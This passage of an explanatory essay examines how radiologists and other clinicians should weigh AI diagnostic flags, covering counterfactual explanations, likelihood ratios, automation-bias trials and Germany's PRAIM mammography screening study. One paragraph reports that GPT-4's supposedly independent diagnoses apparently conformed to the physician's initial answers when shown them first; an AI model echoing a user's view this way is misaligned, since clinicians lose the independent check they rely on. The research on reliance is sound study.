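| Line removed | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Edge smoothed | 0.38 | 0.07 |

If the flag disappears when the line is removed, the radiologist has an undercutting defeater for the flag and can return to her 1% estimate. She shouldn't treat the 0.06 as an all-clear, because nobody has measured how often the software misses cancers in retouched images. Retaking the image on a working machine would be better.

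If the flag depends on the edge, it deserves more weight than an unexamined flag. The earlier system flags 50% of the cancers she judged benign and 5% of the harmless masses, a likelihood ratio of 10. If stray marks account for two of those five percentage points and for none of the correct flags, a flag that remains after stray marks are removed has a ratio of 50/3, or about 17. Her estimate of the chance of cancer should rise from 1% to about 14%, compared with 9% for an unexamined flag. She still has to look at the edge herself, since her close-up views may show that it is smooth.

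### Why an edit can mislead

Many edits can flip the same output. Suppose the line adds 0.15 to the score and the edge adds 0.25. Removing either takes the score below 0.30, so a display that showed only the removal of the line would make the flag look as if it came entirely from an artefact. A radiologist who saw both edits would know that the edge had contributed more.

Some edits also describe patients who could not exist, such as the same woman ten years younger. Sokol and colleagues warn that the basic search often produces results closer to adversarial examples, which are changes that flip the output but mean nothing to a person. In a mammogram, this might be a scatter of faint specks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. The mammogram specks would still be worth reporting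 to the manufacturer, because they show that tiny disturbances can change the software's output.

A realistic picture can mislead in other ways. If a generative model redraws the mass and also changes the tissue around it, the radiologist can't tell which change affected the score. The edited image may also fail to change the classifier's output. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) considers this worse than no explanation because it gives the clinician false reassurance. Developers can catch this failure by running every edited image through the classifier before a doctor sees it.

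Even a realistic edit that flips the output may not identify a cause of the disease. Richens, Lee and Johri (2019), in *Counterfactual diagnosis*, discuss hospitals that treated pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma, so fewer of them died. A model trained on those records would learn that asthma is protective. A counterfactual explanation for a high-risk patient could then be that she would have been at low risk if she had asthma. This would describe the model accurately, but a doctor who took it as a fact about pneumonia would be badly wrong.

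Richens and colleagues prefer to ask a counterfactual question about the patient, whether her symptoms would disappear if the disease were cured. On 1,671 written cases, ranking diseases by such counterfactuals was 77.3% accurate. Ranking them by probability with the same disease model was 72.5% accurate, and 44 doctors averaged 71.4%. The method needs a model of which diseases cause which symptoms, which an ordinary image classifier lacks.

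The difference between what changes the model's output and what causes disease matters more for treatment than for a biopsy, because deciding whether to biopsy requires only the probability of cancer. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation.

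### What clinicians do with counterfactual explanations

There is little evidence from cancer diagnosis, and the main experiments with clinicians concern other tasks. In an early experiment, Lee and Chew (2023, *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. Participants recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's. They then saw the three features that had most influenced the AI's score, and in one of the two conditions they also saw what changes to those features would have altered the score.

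Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong AI outputs, but the therapists also rejected more right ones. In each condition, the seven therapists together faced 35 wrong outputs and 21 right ones. With counterfactuals, they rejected 11 more of the wrong outputs (an increase of 31 percentage points) and 6 more of the right ones (29 points). They had apparently become more sceptical of the AI's outputs in general. This helped overall because the AI was wrong in five cases out of eight. If the effects stayed the same size, counterfactuals would make therapists less accurate with any system that was right more than about 52% of the time.

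The laypeople were better than the therapists at telling wrong outputs from right ones, though the groups were too small to support much of a comparison. With counterfactuals, the laypeople rejected 28 more of 50 wrong outputs and 4 more of 30 right ones. Counterfactuals also lengthened the therapists' average decision from 49 to 70 seconds. Across both groups, counterfactuals lowered stated trust in the AI from 74 to 45 out of 100, closer to its accuracy of 37.5% on these cases.

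A larger study in 2026 found less support for counterfactuals. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for the same predictions. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated their agreement that each type had increased their trust. The average was 0.54 for feature attribution and 0.37 for counterfactuals. Attribution also led them to change their ranking of the patient's most important features more often. These results mostly show which explanations clinicians prefer. The five patients were invented, and an expert had confirmed that they all looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether counterfactuals help anyone catch a wrong prediction.

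The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates an experiment with 118 people as the most rigorous of those it covers. In that experiment, counterfactual images did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) does not test whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models and leaves that to future work.

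The study closest to cancer care is about prescribing. According to *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 oncology physicians and pharmacists about five types of explanation, including counterfactuals. The participants generally liked having explanations but remained sceptical.

The form of a counterfactual may also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations that gave an interval of values significantly increased people's reliance on the AI, while those that gave a single value did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. More reliance helps patients only when the AI is right, so this result doesn't settle which form a hospital should choose.

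### Whether the flag tracks the truth

An edited image can show what the software responded to, but the radiologist also wants to know whether the flag depends on cancer being present. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that knowledge requires a belief that tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. If a nurse checks a healthy patient with a thermometer stuck at 37 °C, she forms a true belief that he has no fever, but she would have believed the same if he had one.

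The software's error data allow a rough answer. If its specificity is 95%, it flags 5% of women without cancer, so it probably wouldn't have flagged this woman if she had no cancer. (Philosophers call this condition "sensitivity", although the matching medical figure is specificity.) But without cancer, she would most likely have a benign mass instead. So the relevant figure is the false-alarm rate for benign masses that resemble hers, which, as noted earlier, can be much higher than the published rate.

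For the same reason, erasing the mass from the image, as Garcia and colleagues' method does, would not show the radiologist whether the software can tell a malignant mass from a benign one. If the flag disappeared, she would learn only that the software had responded to the mass.

Diagnostic software can also be accurate on average even when its output for a particular patient doesn't depend on whether she has the disease. Suppose the software flags nearly every surgical scar but still has 95% specificity because few women have one. If a woman has a cancer beside her scar, the flag is correct, but the software would have flagged her without the cancer. Her radiologist could run the software on a mammogram from years before. If it gave the scar the same score then, the new flag is little evidence of cancer, though an early tumour could have been present in the old image too.

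Error data describe how the software performs under test conditions. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* explains Duncan Pritchard's account of knowledge with a football example. We credit a player with skill at penalties if she scores reliably in decent weather, without expecting her to do the same in a monsoon. Similarly, a specificity measured on sharp images gives little idea of what the software would return for a blurred one. Pritchard argues that even a reliable ability is not enough for knowledge, because a person can use it and still be right by luck. Schmidt and colleagues have a similar worry about a doctor who can't rule out a malfunction.

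Cancer can still be unlikely after a flag that probably would not have appeared without it. In version A, such a flag raised the chance of cancer only from 1% to 15%, because so few of these patients had cancer.

### What the doctor would have concluded alone

Suppose the radiologist in version B cancels the biopsy because the software cleared the mass, and the mass turns out to be cancer. Whether the software caused the miss depends on what she would have done without it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use the term "counterfactual false negative" for a cancer that the doctor misses with AI but would have found alone.

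If she recorded "20%, biopsy" before opening the output, the file contains good evidence of what she would have done without it. If she saw the output first, she and any reviewer have to reconstruct her unaided view after learning the answer, and hindsight makes a missed cancer look obvious. In a lawsuit mentioned by Lehner and Yeo, which did not involve AI, a radiologist's expert witnesses argued that nobody could have seen the cancer without knowing where to look, but the plaintiff still received over $800,000.

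A radiologist's first reading is much better evidence of what she would have done without AI than her memory is, but it is imperfect. If she knows that software will check her work, she may read faster than she would alone, or more carefully because she expects a comparison.

Without such records, a clinic can get a distorted picture of what the software does. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with invented figures, which come to the following per 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer:

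| Effect of using AI | Patients | Chance that a review documents it | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found that the doctor would have missed | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Cancer missed that the doctor would have found | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| False alarm that the doctor would have avoided | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| False alarm avoided that the doctor would have raised | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |

With the software, the clinic finds 15 more cancers and raises 20 fewer false alarms, so patients are better off. But clinics investigate missed cancers and rarely investigate correct diagnoses, so this clinic would document the eight cancers missed because of the software and almost none of those found because of it.

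Lehner and Yeo then assign each outcome a value from the clinic's point of view. The average value per patient is 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. When they add the consequences of the documented cases, including a heavy penalty for a miss that the doctor would have avoided alone, the value with AI drops to 0.15. A clinic that cared only about this total would refuse software that helps its patients. If it documented every case in the table, however, the total would be about 0.54 with the same values. Recording first readings would help it do this, but it would also need to follow patients long enough to confirm who had cancer.

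If a doctor fears giving up a correct diagnosis more than keeping a wrong one, she also has a personal reason to order a biopsy even when the software has cleared the patient. But refusing to use AI carries a legal risk, since *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* suggests that a physician could in principle be liable if the software would have prevented her mistake. For a patient with cancer, a missed diagnosis does the same harm whether the doctor made the mistake alone or by following the software. On Lehner and Yeo's figures, using the software lowers the chance of a missed diagnosis for such a patient from 27.5% to 20%.

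## How doctors respond in experiments when the AI disagrees

Lehner and Yeo's figures are invented, but experiments can measure how often an AI system leads doctors to give up a correct diagnosis and how often a wrong one. The researchers know the correct diagnosis in each case and control when the doctor sees the AI's output.

### Two rates that overall accuracy hides

Appropriate reliance means following the AI system when it is right and keeping one's own view when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the ways of measuring it. Two rates that they trace to Schemmer and colleagues apply directly to disagreements:

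- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose three doctors read the same 100 scans. Alone, each is right about 70 of them, and the software is right about 80. Doctor and software are both right on 60 scans, only the software is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. After seeing the software's output, the doctors end up as follows:

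| | Switches to correct advice | Keeps a correct view | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Dr B | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
| Dr C | 15 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 80 |

All three improve from 70 to 80, but Dr A has copied the software, while Dr B has never given up a correct diagnosis because the software disagreed. The difference would show if the software got worse. Suppose that on the next 100 scans both are right on 50, only the software is right on 10, and only the doctor is right on 20. If their habits stay the same, Dr A is right on 60 scans, fewer than the 70 she would have got right alone, and Dr B is right on 75.

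Measures of agreement don't show this either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. Dr A has the highest switch fraction of the three, which is good only if the system is rarely wrong.

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older definition of over-reliance, which includes any case where a person ends up with the system's wrong answer, even if she had reached it before seeing the output. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about how doctors behave.

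### Trials that planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in the abilities and limits of language models. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers randomly chose half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

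Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians given the unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If that group did as well as the first on its unaltered cases, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered ones. The wrong advice made the physicians much less accurate, but they still named the right diagnosis in most altered cases, perhaps sometimes because they hadn't consulted the chatbot.

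Both groups received advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If physicians working alone would have been right 65% of the time, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and most of the gap between the groups came from right advice helping the other group. The averages also don't show how many physicians had the correct diagnosis and abandoned it. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the level without AI.

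*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy for automation bias. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The design partly follows that of the Pakistani trial, but both groups faced the errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. The treatment group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

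The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, so it was more than the nudge described in the title. A person had inserted the errors into another model's answer, which may have made them easy for the three models to detect. The three models would be less useful for catching a mistake that all four models tend to make.

### When the AI makes its own mistakes

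Other trials did not alter the AI's answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which scored 87% on average without a physician. Twenty-seven physicians read its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and then read its analysis with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

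The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and nearly all of the drops were by a single point. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85% overall, but the difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher.

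That result seems to favour showing the AI's answer first, but the order also changed the AI's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. GPT-4 apparently conformed to the diagnoses it was given, as did the models Lopez and colleagues tested. Physicians who went first may therefore have had less disagreement to learn from.

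Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested advice that appears while the doctor is still talking to the patient. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. Chance decided in which consultations they saw suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. (The company that makes the assistant appears among the study's affiliations.)

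The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. The advice could therefore account for at most 17 percentage points of the assisted figure, and this difference was not statistically significant. A study without the unassisted figure might have reported that doctors follow wrong advice more than half the time.

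Doctors can perform poorly on hard cases without AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed 228 physicians who managed complex, written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician handled one randomly selected case without advice. They chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of these cases, so many would have been wrong whatever the AI recommended.

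### First and final answers in dermatology

To measure the two reliance rates, an experiment needs the doctor's answer before the AI's is shown, and enough cases where the two disagree. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They committed to an answer, then saw the answer from a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with passages from the system's sources, and could revise their own. No physicians were randomly assigned to work without the system.

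The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| At first | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the AI's advice would have corrected their answer, the physicians accepted it 110 out of 171 times (64%), a measure called relative AI reliance. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, they kept their answer 31 out of 48 times (65%), which is called relative self-reliance.

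The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they switched in 64% of the cases where only the AI was right and abandoned their own answer in 35% of the cases where only they were right. Yet copying the AI every time would have made them right in 644 cases instead of 608. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the AI 78% of the time, so a doctor who could not tell these cases apart would have had good reason to switch in all of them. Her self-reliance would then have been zero, even though what she knew justified each switch. The two rates measure decisions against the correct answer, which the doctor does not know when she decides.

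The source passages seem to have influenced whether physicians changed their answers. When the AI was wrong and the physician right, physicians who thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept their own in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. But the numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously.

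### False confirmation

In the last row of the table, the physician and the AI were both wrong, and none of the 44 final answers was correct. These cases account for about a third of the 128 final errors, but neither reliance rate includes them, because both rates count only cases in which one party was right.

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, sorts the errors of doctors who use AI into three kinds. In a true conflict error, the doctor is wrong and rejects correct advice. In a false conflict error, she is right and wrong advice persuades her to change. In false confirmation, doctor and AI system agree on a diagnosis that is wrong. (Some of the 44 dermatology cases may not fit this definition, because on a multiple-choice question two parties can choose different wrong answers.)

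Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children using data from earlier medical studies. The physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed each case, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with an explanation added. Over two-thirds of the errors in their 330 diagnoses were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis. The physicians tended not to look for more information once the AI had agreed with them.

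A study that examines only disagreements will miss cases where the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. Even if she was wrong before she saw the output, agreement can remove a doubt that would have led her to order another test. Suppose that in version A the software clears the mass instead of flagging it. If the radiologist multiplies her odds by the published ratio of 0.105, her estimate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and she may cancel the six-month follow-up. If the mass is cancer and the software tends to miss the same cancers she does, her estimate should have dropped much less, and the patient has lost the follow-up that would have caught the cancer.

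Doctors and the AI are both wrong on the same question more often than chance would predict. In the dermatology study, the physicians were initially wrong in 29% of decisions and the AI in 12.5%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Some questions are hard for both doctors and the AI, which is enough to produce this pattern even if the AI learned nothing from doctors' mistakes.

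To detect the harm, an experiment would have to include cases that the doctor and the AI both get wrong, and record whether the AI's agreement makes the doctor more confident or less likely to order a test. Recording only the final diagnosis would miss the harm, because the diagnosis doesn't change.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

The best-known experiment in breast imaging is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made its suggested BI-RADS category correct for the first 10 mammograms. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

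*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with a better baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were on harmless features of the vessels. The table shows how readers in both studies responded to wrong output.

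| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Scans with a false mark, rated unremarkable: mark hidden | Mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures, like those from the Pakistani trial, compare doctors given right advice with doctors given wrong advice, so they overstate how much wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with reading alone. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, and they would very likely have done better without it.

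The aneurysm figures do have a comparison with unaided readings, but each is based on only 30 readings. Any rise in suspicion also counts as a change for the worse. A reader who moved one step up from "unremarkable" because the software had marked a vessel may have responded sensibly, since the mark was some evidence of an aneurysm. The change would be a mistake only if she moved too far, or if a second look should have shown her that the bulge was harmless.

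A 2026 study of radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protects against automation bias. The residents judged written breast imaging cases with AI risk estimates, and those at the higher level of training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. The analysis covered only 20 residents, and the researchers want larger groups to confirm the effect.

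Wrong advice from a human colleague can mislead doctors too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with second readers who followed a human one. When the first read was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. The second readers seem to have been warier of the software, and they also dismissed a few of its correct flags. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

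### How doctors revise their estimates

These experiments record whether a doctor changed her answer. Belief-updating experiments also measure how much her estimate changed and compare that with how much it should have changed.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions as probabilities, such as the probability of pneumonia. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists underweighting the predictions and double-counting evidence they shared with the AI.

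The same person can make both mistakes, even though the first makes her move too little and the second makes her move too much. Suppose the radiologist in version A ignores any overlap and uses the published likelihood ratio of 18, but gives it only half its weight. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for evidence, halving the weight means multiplying her odds by the square root of 18, about 4.2. Her estimate rises from 1% to 4%.

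If the ratio among masses she has judged benign is really 10, she should have reached 9%, so she relied on the flag too little. If the overlap is severe and the ratio is really 2, she should have ended just under the 2% threshold for a biopsy, so she relied on it too much. The same habit makes her rely on the flag too little for one kind of mass and too much for another, and an average over both kinds could make her reliance look about right.

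In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists diagnose growths in colonoscopy videos, with and without an AI system. The endoscopists followed the system more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They appeared to weigh their own certainty in each case against the system's. Together, the endoscopists and the system were more accurate than either alone.

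*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) found that good AI support made a large group of clinicians more accurate at classifying skin lesions, and the least experienced gained the most. Faulty support misled clinicians in the same group at every level of experience, including experts.

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses with an AI system whose advice was sometimes wrong. When the advice conflicted with their own reasoning, some physicians checked that reasoning and some checked the system's. Wrong diagnoses often came from failures to do one or the other. A physician might rely on a general belief about the AI or her own skill without returning to the patient's data, or she might recheck the data too superficially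 to find the mistake.

When the software flags something a radiologist didn't expect, she therefore has to consider how reliable the software is. She also has to work out what the image would show if the software were right, and then look for it.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that experience with a faulty system may not teach doctors when to ignore it. An AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability made a difference. A clinic that took biopsies only from masses its software had flagged would be misled in a similar way, because it would see the software's successes but not its misses.

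### Why some studies find too much reliance and others too little

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, while others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or scrutinised AI outputs more. Much of this conflict may be due to the cases that researchers chose. The dermatology data could be used to show either over-reliance on AI or resistance to it. In the 48 cases where the AI was wrong and the physician right, physicians gave up 35% of their correct answers. But among the final errors, 61 were wrong answers that physicians kept against correct advice, and only 17 were correct answers that they gave up for wrong advice.

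The system's error rate determines which problem leaves more patients without a correct diagnosis. At the switching rates in the dermatology study, the AI would do more harm than good once the cases where only the physician was right outnumbered those where only the AI was right by about 1.8 to 1. The study was far from that point, since only the physician was right in 48 cases and only the AI in 171. In planted-error trials, researchers change this balance on purpose. These trials are useful for finding out what happens when advice is wrong, but they can't show whether a clinic would be better off without the AI.

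How often the system errs can also change how doctors behave. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave readers a reason to trust the eleventh. By contrast, the 2026 review describes studies in which trust collapsed after a mistake, even though the system was performing within its expected range. A doctor who has just seen the software miss an obvious tumour might reject its next five flags, though one miss is weak evidence that its error rate is higher than she thought.

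The findings on experience conflict. In the mammogram and aneurysm studies, very experienced readers were best at resisting wrong AI output. But when Rosenbacke reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians, he found that the correct diagnoses overturned by wrong advice cancelled most of the gains from correct advice. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians.

One possible explanation is that experts have more correct diagnoses to lose. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 lesions. An expert who would have been right about 80 of them gives up a quarter of those diagnoses, losing 20. A novice who would have been right about 30 gives up half, losing 15. The expert loses more correct diagnoses even though she resists wrong advice better. She also has fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the net effect on her can be worse. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct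 diagnoses a doctor keeps when the AI is wrong, would be 75% for the expert and 50% for the novice. It measures resistance to wrong advice separately from initial accuracy.

The timing of the AI's answer also matters. Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis may defend it, and Rosenbacke found that some physicians clung to an initial diagnosis that was wrong. Doctors who record an answer before seeing the AI's should therefore keep more of their correct diagnoses, but also reject more correct advice. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first answer, so their results may understate how much people follow AI output shown from the start. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more when the AI's answer came first. Everett and colleagues found that the AI-first group scored higher, which is compatible with greater deference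 because following a system that averages 87% will usually help a physician who averages 75%.

Tasks also differ in how easily a doctor can check the AI's output. A mark on a blood vessel shows her where to look, and an expert may see at once that it is a normal branching point. A suggested BI-RADS category gives her nothing specific to check, and checking a rare diagnosis from a chatbot might take an hour of reading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify. This could explain why very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm marks while very experienced radiologists often followed false mammogram categories, although the two groups also differed in specialty and in the systems they used.

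### What a laboratory reading cannot show

Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers usually enrich their test sets with cancers to avoid having to show each radiologist thousands of normal images. This changes what an AI flag means. Take the system assumed earlier, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | 200 test images, half with cancer | 10,000 women, 1% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
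| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 5 | 495 |
| Missed cancers | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 15% |

A radiologist who accepted every flag would be right 95% of the time in the laboratory and 15% of the time in the clinic. If she realises that cancer is more common in the test than in the clinic, she has good reason to accept flags in the test that she should question at work. Doctors in a study may therefore switch to correct advice more often than they would in the clinic.

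She also has to resist a different kind of wrong advice. Most of the system's errors on the test images are missed cancers, so a doctor's self-reliance there mainly reflects whether she ignores false all-clears. Among the 10,000 women, nearly all of its errors are false flags. A doctor could be good at resisting one kind of error and bad at resisting the other, because a false flag gives her a specific place to inspect and a false all-clear doesn't. In the double-reading study, the AI matched the human first readers' sensitivity but raised more false alarms, which would reduce its overall accuracy more in a population where almost everyone is healthy than in the study's cancer-enriched sample.

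Doctors in experiments also work without the usual pressures. *Trust or Verify*, the protocol of the Pakistani trial, lists extended shifts and reduced vigilance among the things that may make physicians accept a chatbot's advice uncritically, but a 75-minute session can't reproduce a long shift. Participants also don't send patients home with untreated cancers or have to explain needless biopsies. Real consequences might make doctors check more carefully, or make them follow the software so that they can point to its advice if they are wrong.

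Doctors' behaviour can change over months of using an AI, which a single-session experiment won't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after a hospital system began using AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Over time, they became substantially less likely to disagree with its positive findings. This could mean they had learned when it was right or had stopped checking.

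Most experiments also require doctors to give a final answer immediately. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. Suppose the flag in version A leads the radiologist to order an ultrasound, which shows that the mass is a harmless cyst. An experiment that let her answer only "benign" or "malignant" would record that she had kept her view against wrong advice, and would score her the same as a colleague who never looked at the flag.

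## What happens to disagreements in cancer screening and hospital practice

In a screening programme, a disagreement about a mammogram leads to review by several people and further tests before any biopsy. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they meet a senior colleague in a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging, such as an ultrasound. That imaging may lead to a biopsy.

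Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through screening in a study known as PRAIM. For every 1,000 women, about 118 mammograms reached a conference of radiologists, which dismissed nearly two-thirds of them and recalled 42 women. Ten of those women had a biopsy, and six had cancer. Since radiologists overrule one another this often, a high rate of overruling software does not by itself show that they mistrust it.

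### The safety net in the German programme

PRAIM ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023, using software from Vara, a company listed among the study's affiliations. The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before she opens them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing until she has done her own reading. If she reads one of these as normal, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious region and prompts her to accept or reject the suggestion. This is much like version A of the breast case, except that the radiologist has seen nothing worth a recall.

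Radiologists used the software for 260,739 of the women, with these results:

| Step | Examinations | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of women |
| Radiologist had read it as normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

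At least 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw were on examinations of women with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would have gone undetected without the alerts. That is true only if the second reader, who often worked without the software, had not flagged the same examinations.

The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and when the study appeared, nobody knew how many of those women had cancer. If one in a hundred did, the radiologists sorted the alerts very well, because 19% of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. If one in ten did, they rejected the alerts for over a third of the flagged women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

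The radiologists seem to have looked again when the software raised an alert. They spent a median of 99 seconds on those examinations, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag.

The opposite disagreement, as in version B, was more common. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a conference although the software had tagged them "normal". The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, 82 had a biopsy, and 20 had cancer. About 1% of the recalled women had cancer, which is below the 2% threshold for a biopsy. But a recall usually means only more imaging, so its threshold should be lower. The extra imaging spared most of the recalled women a biopsy, and about one in four of the biopsies found cancer.

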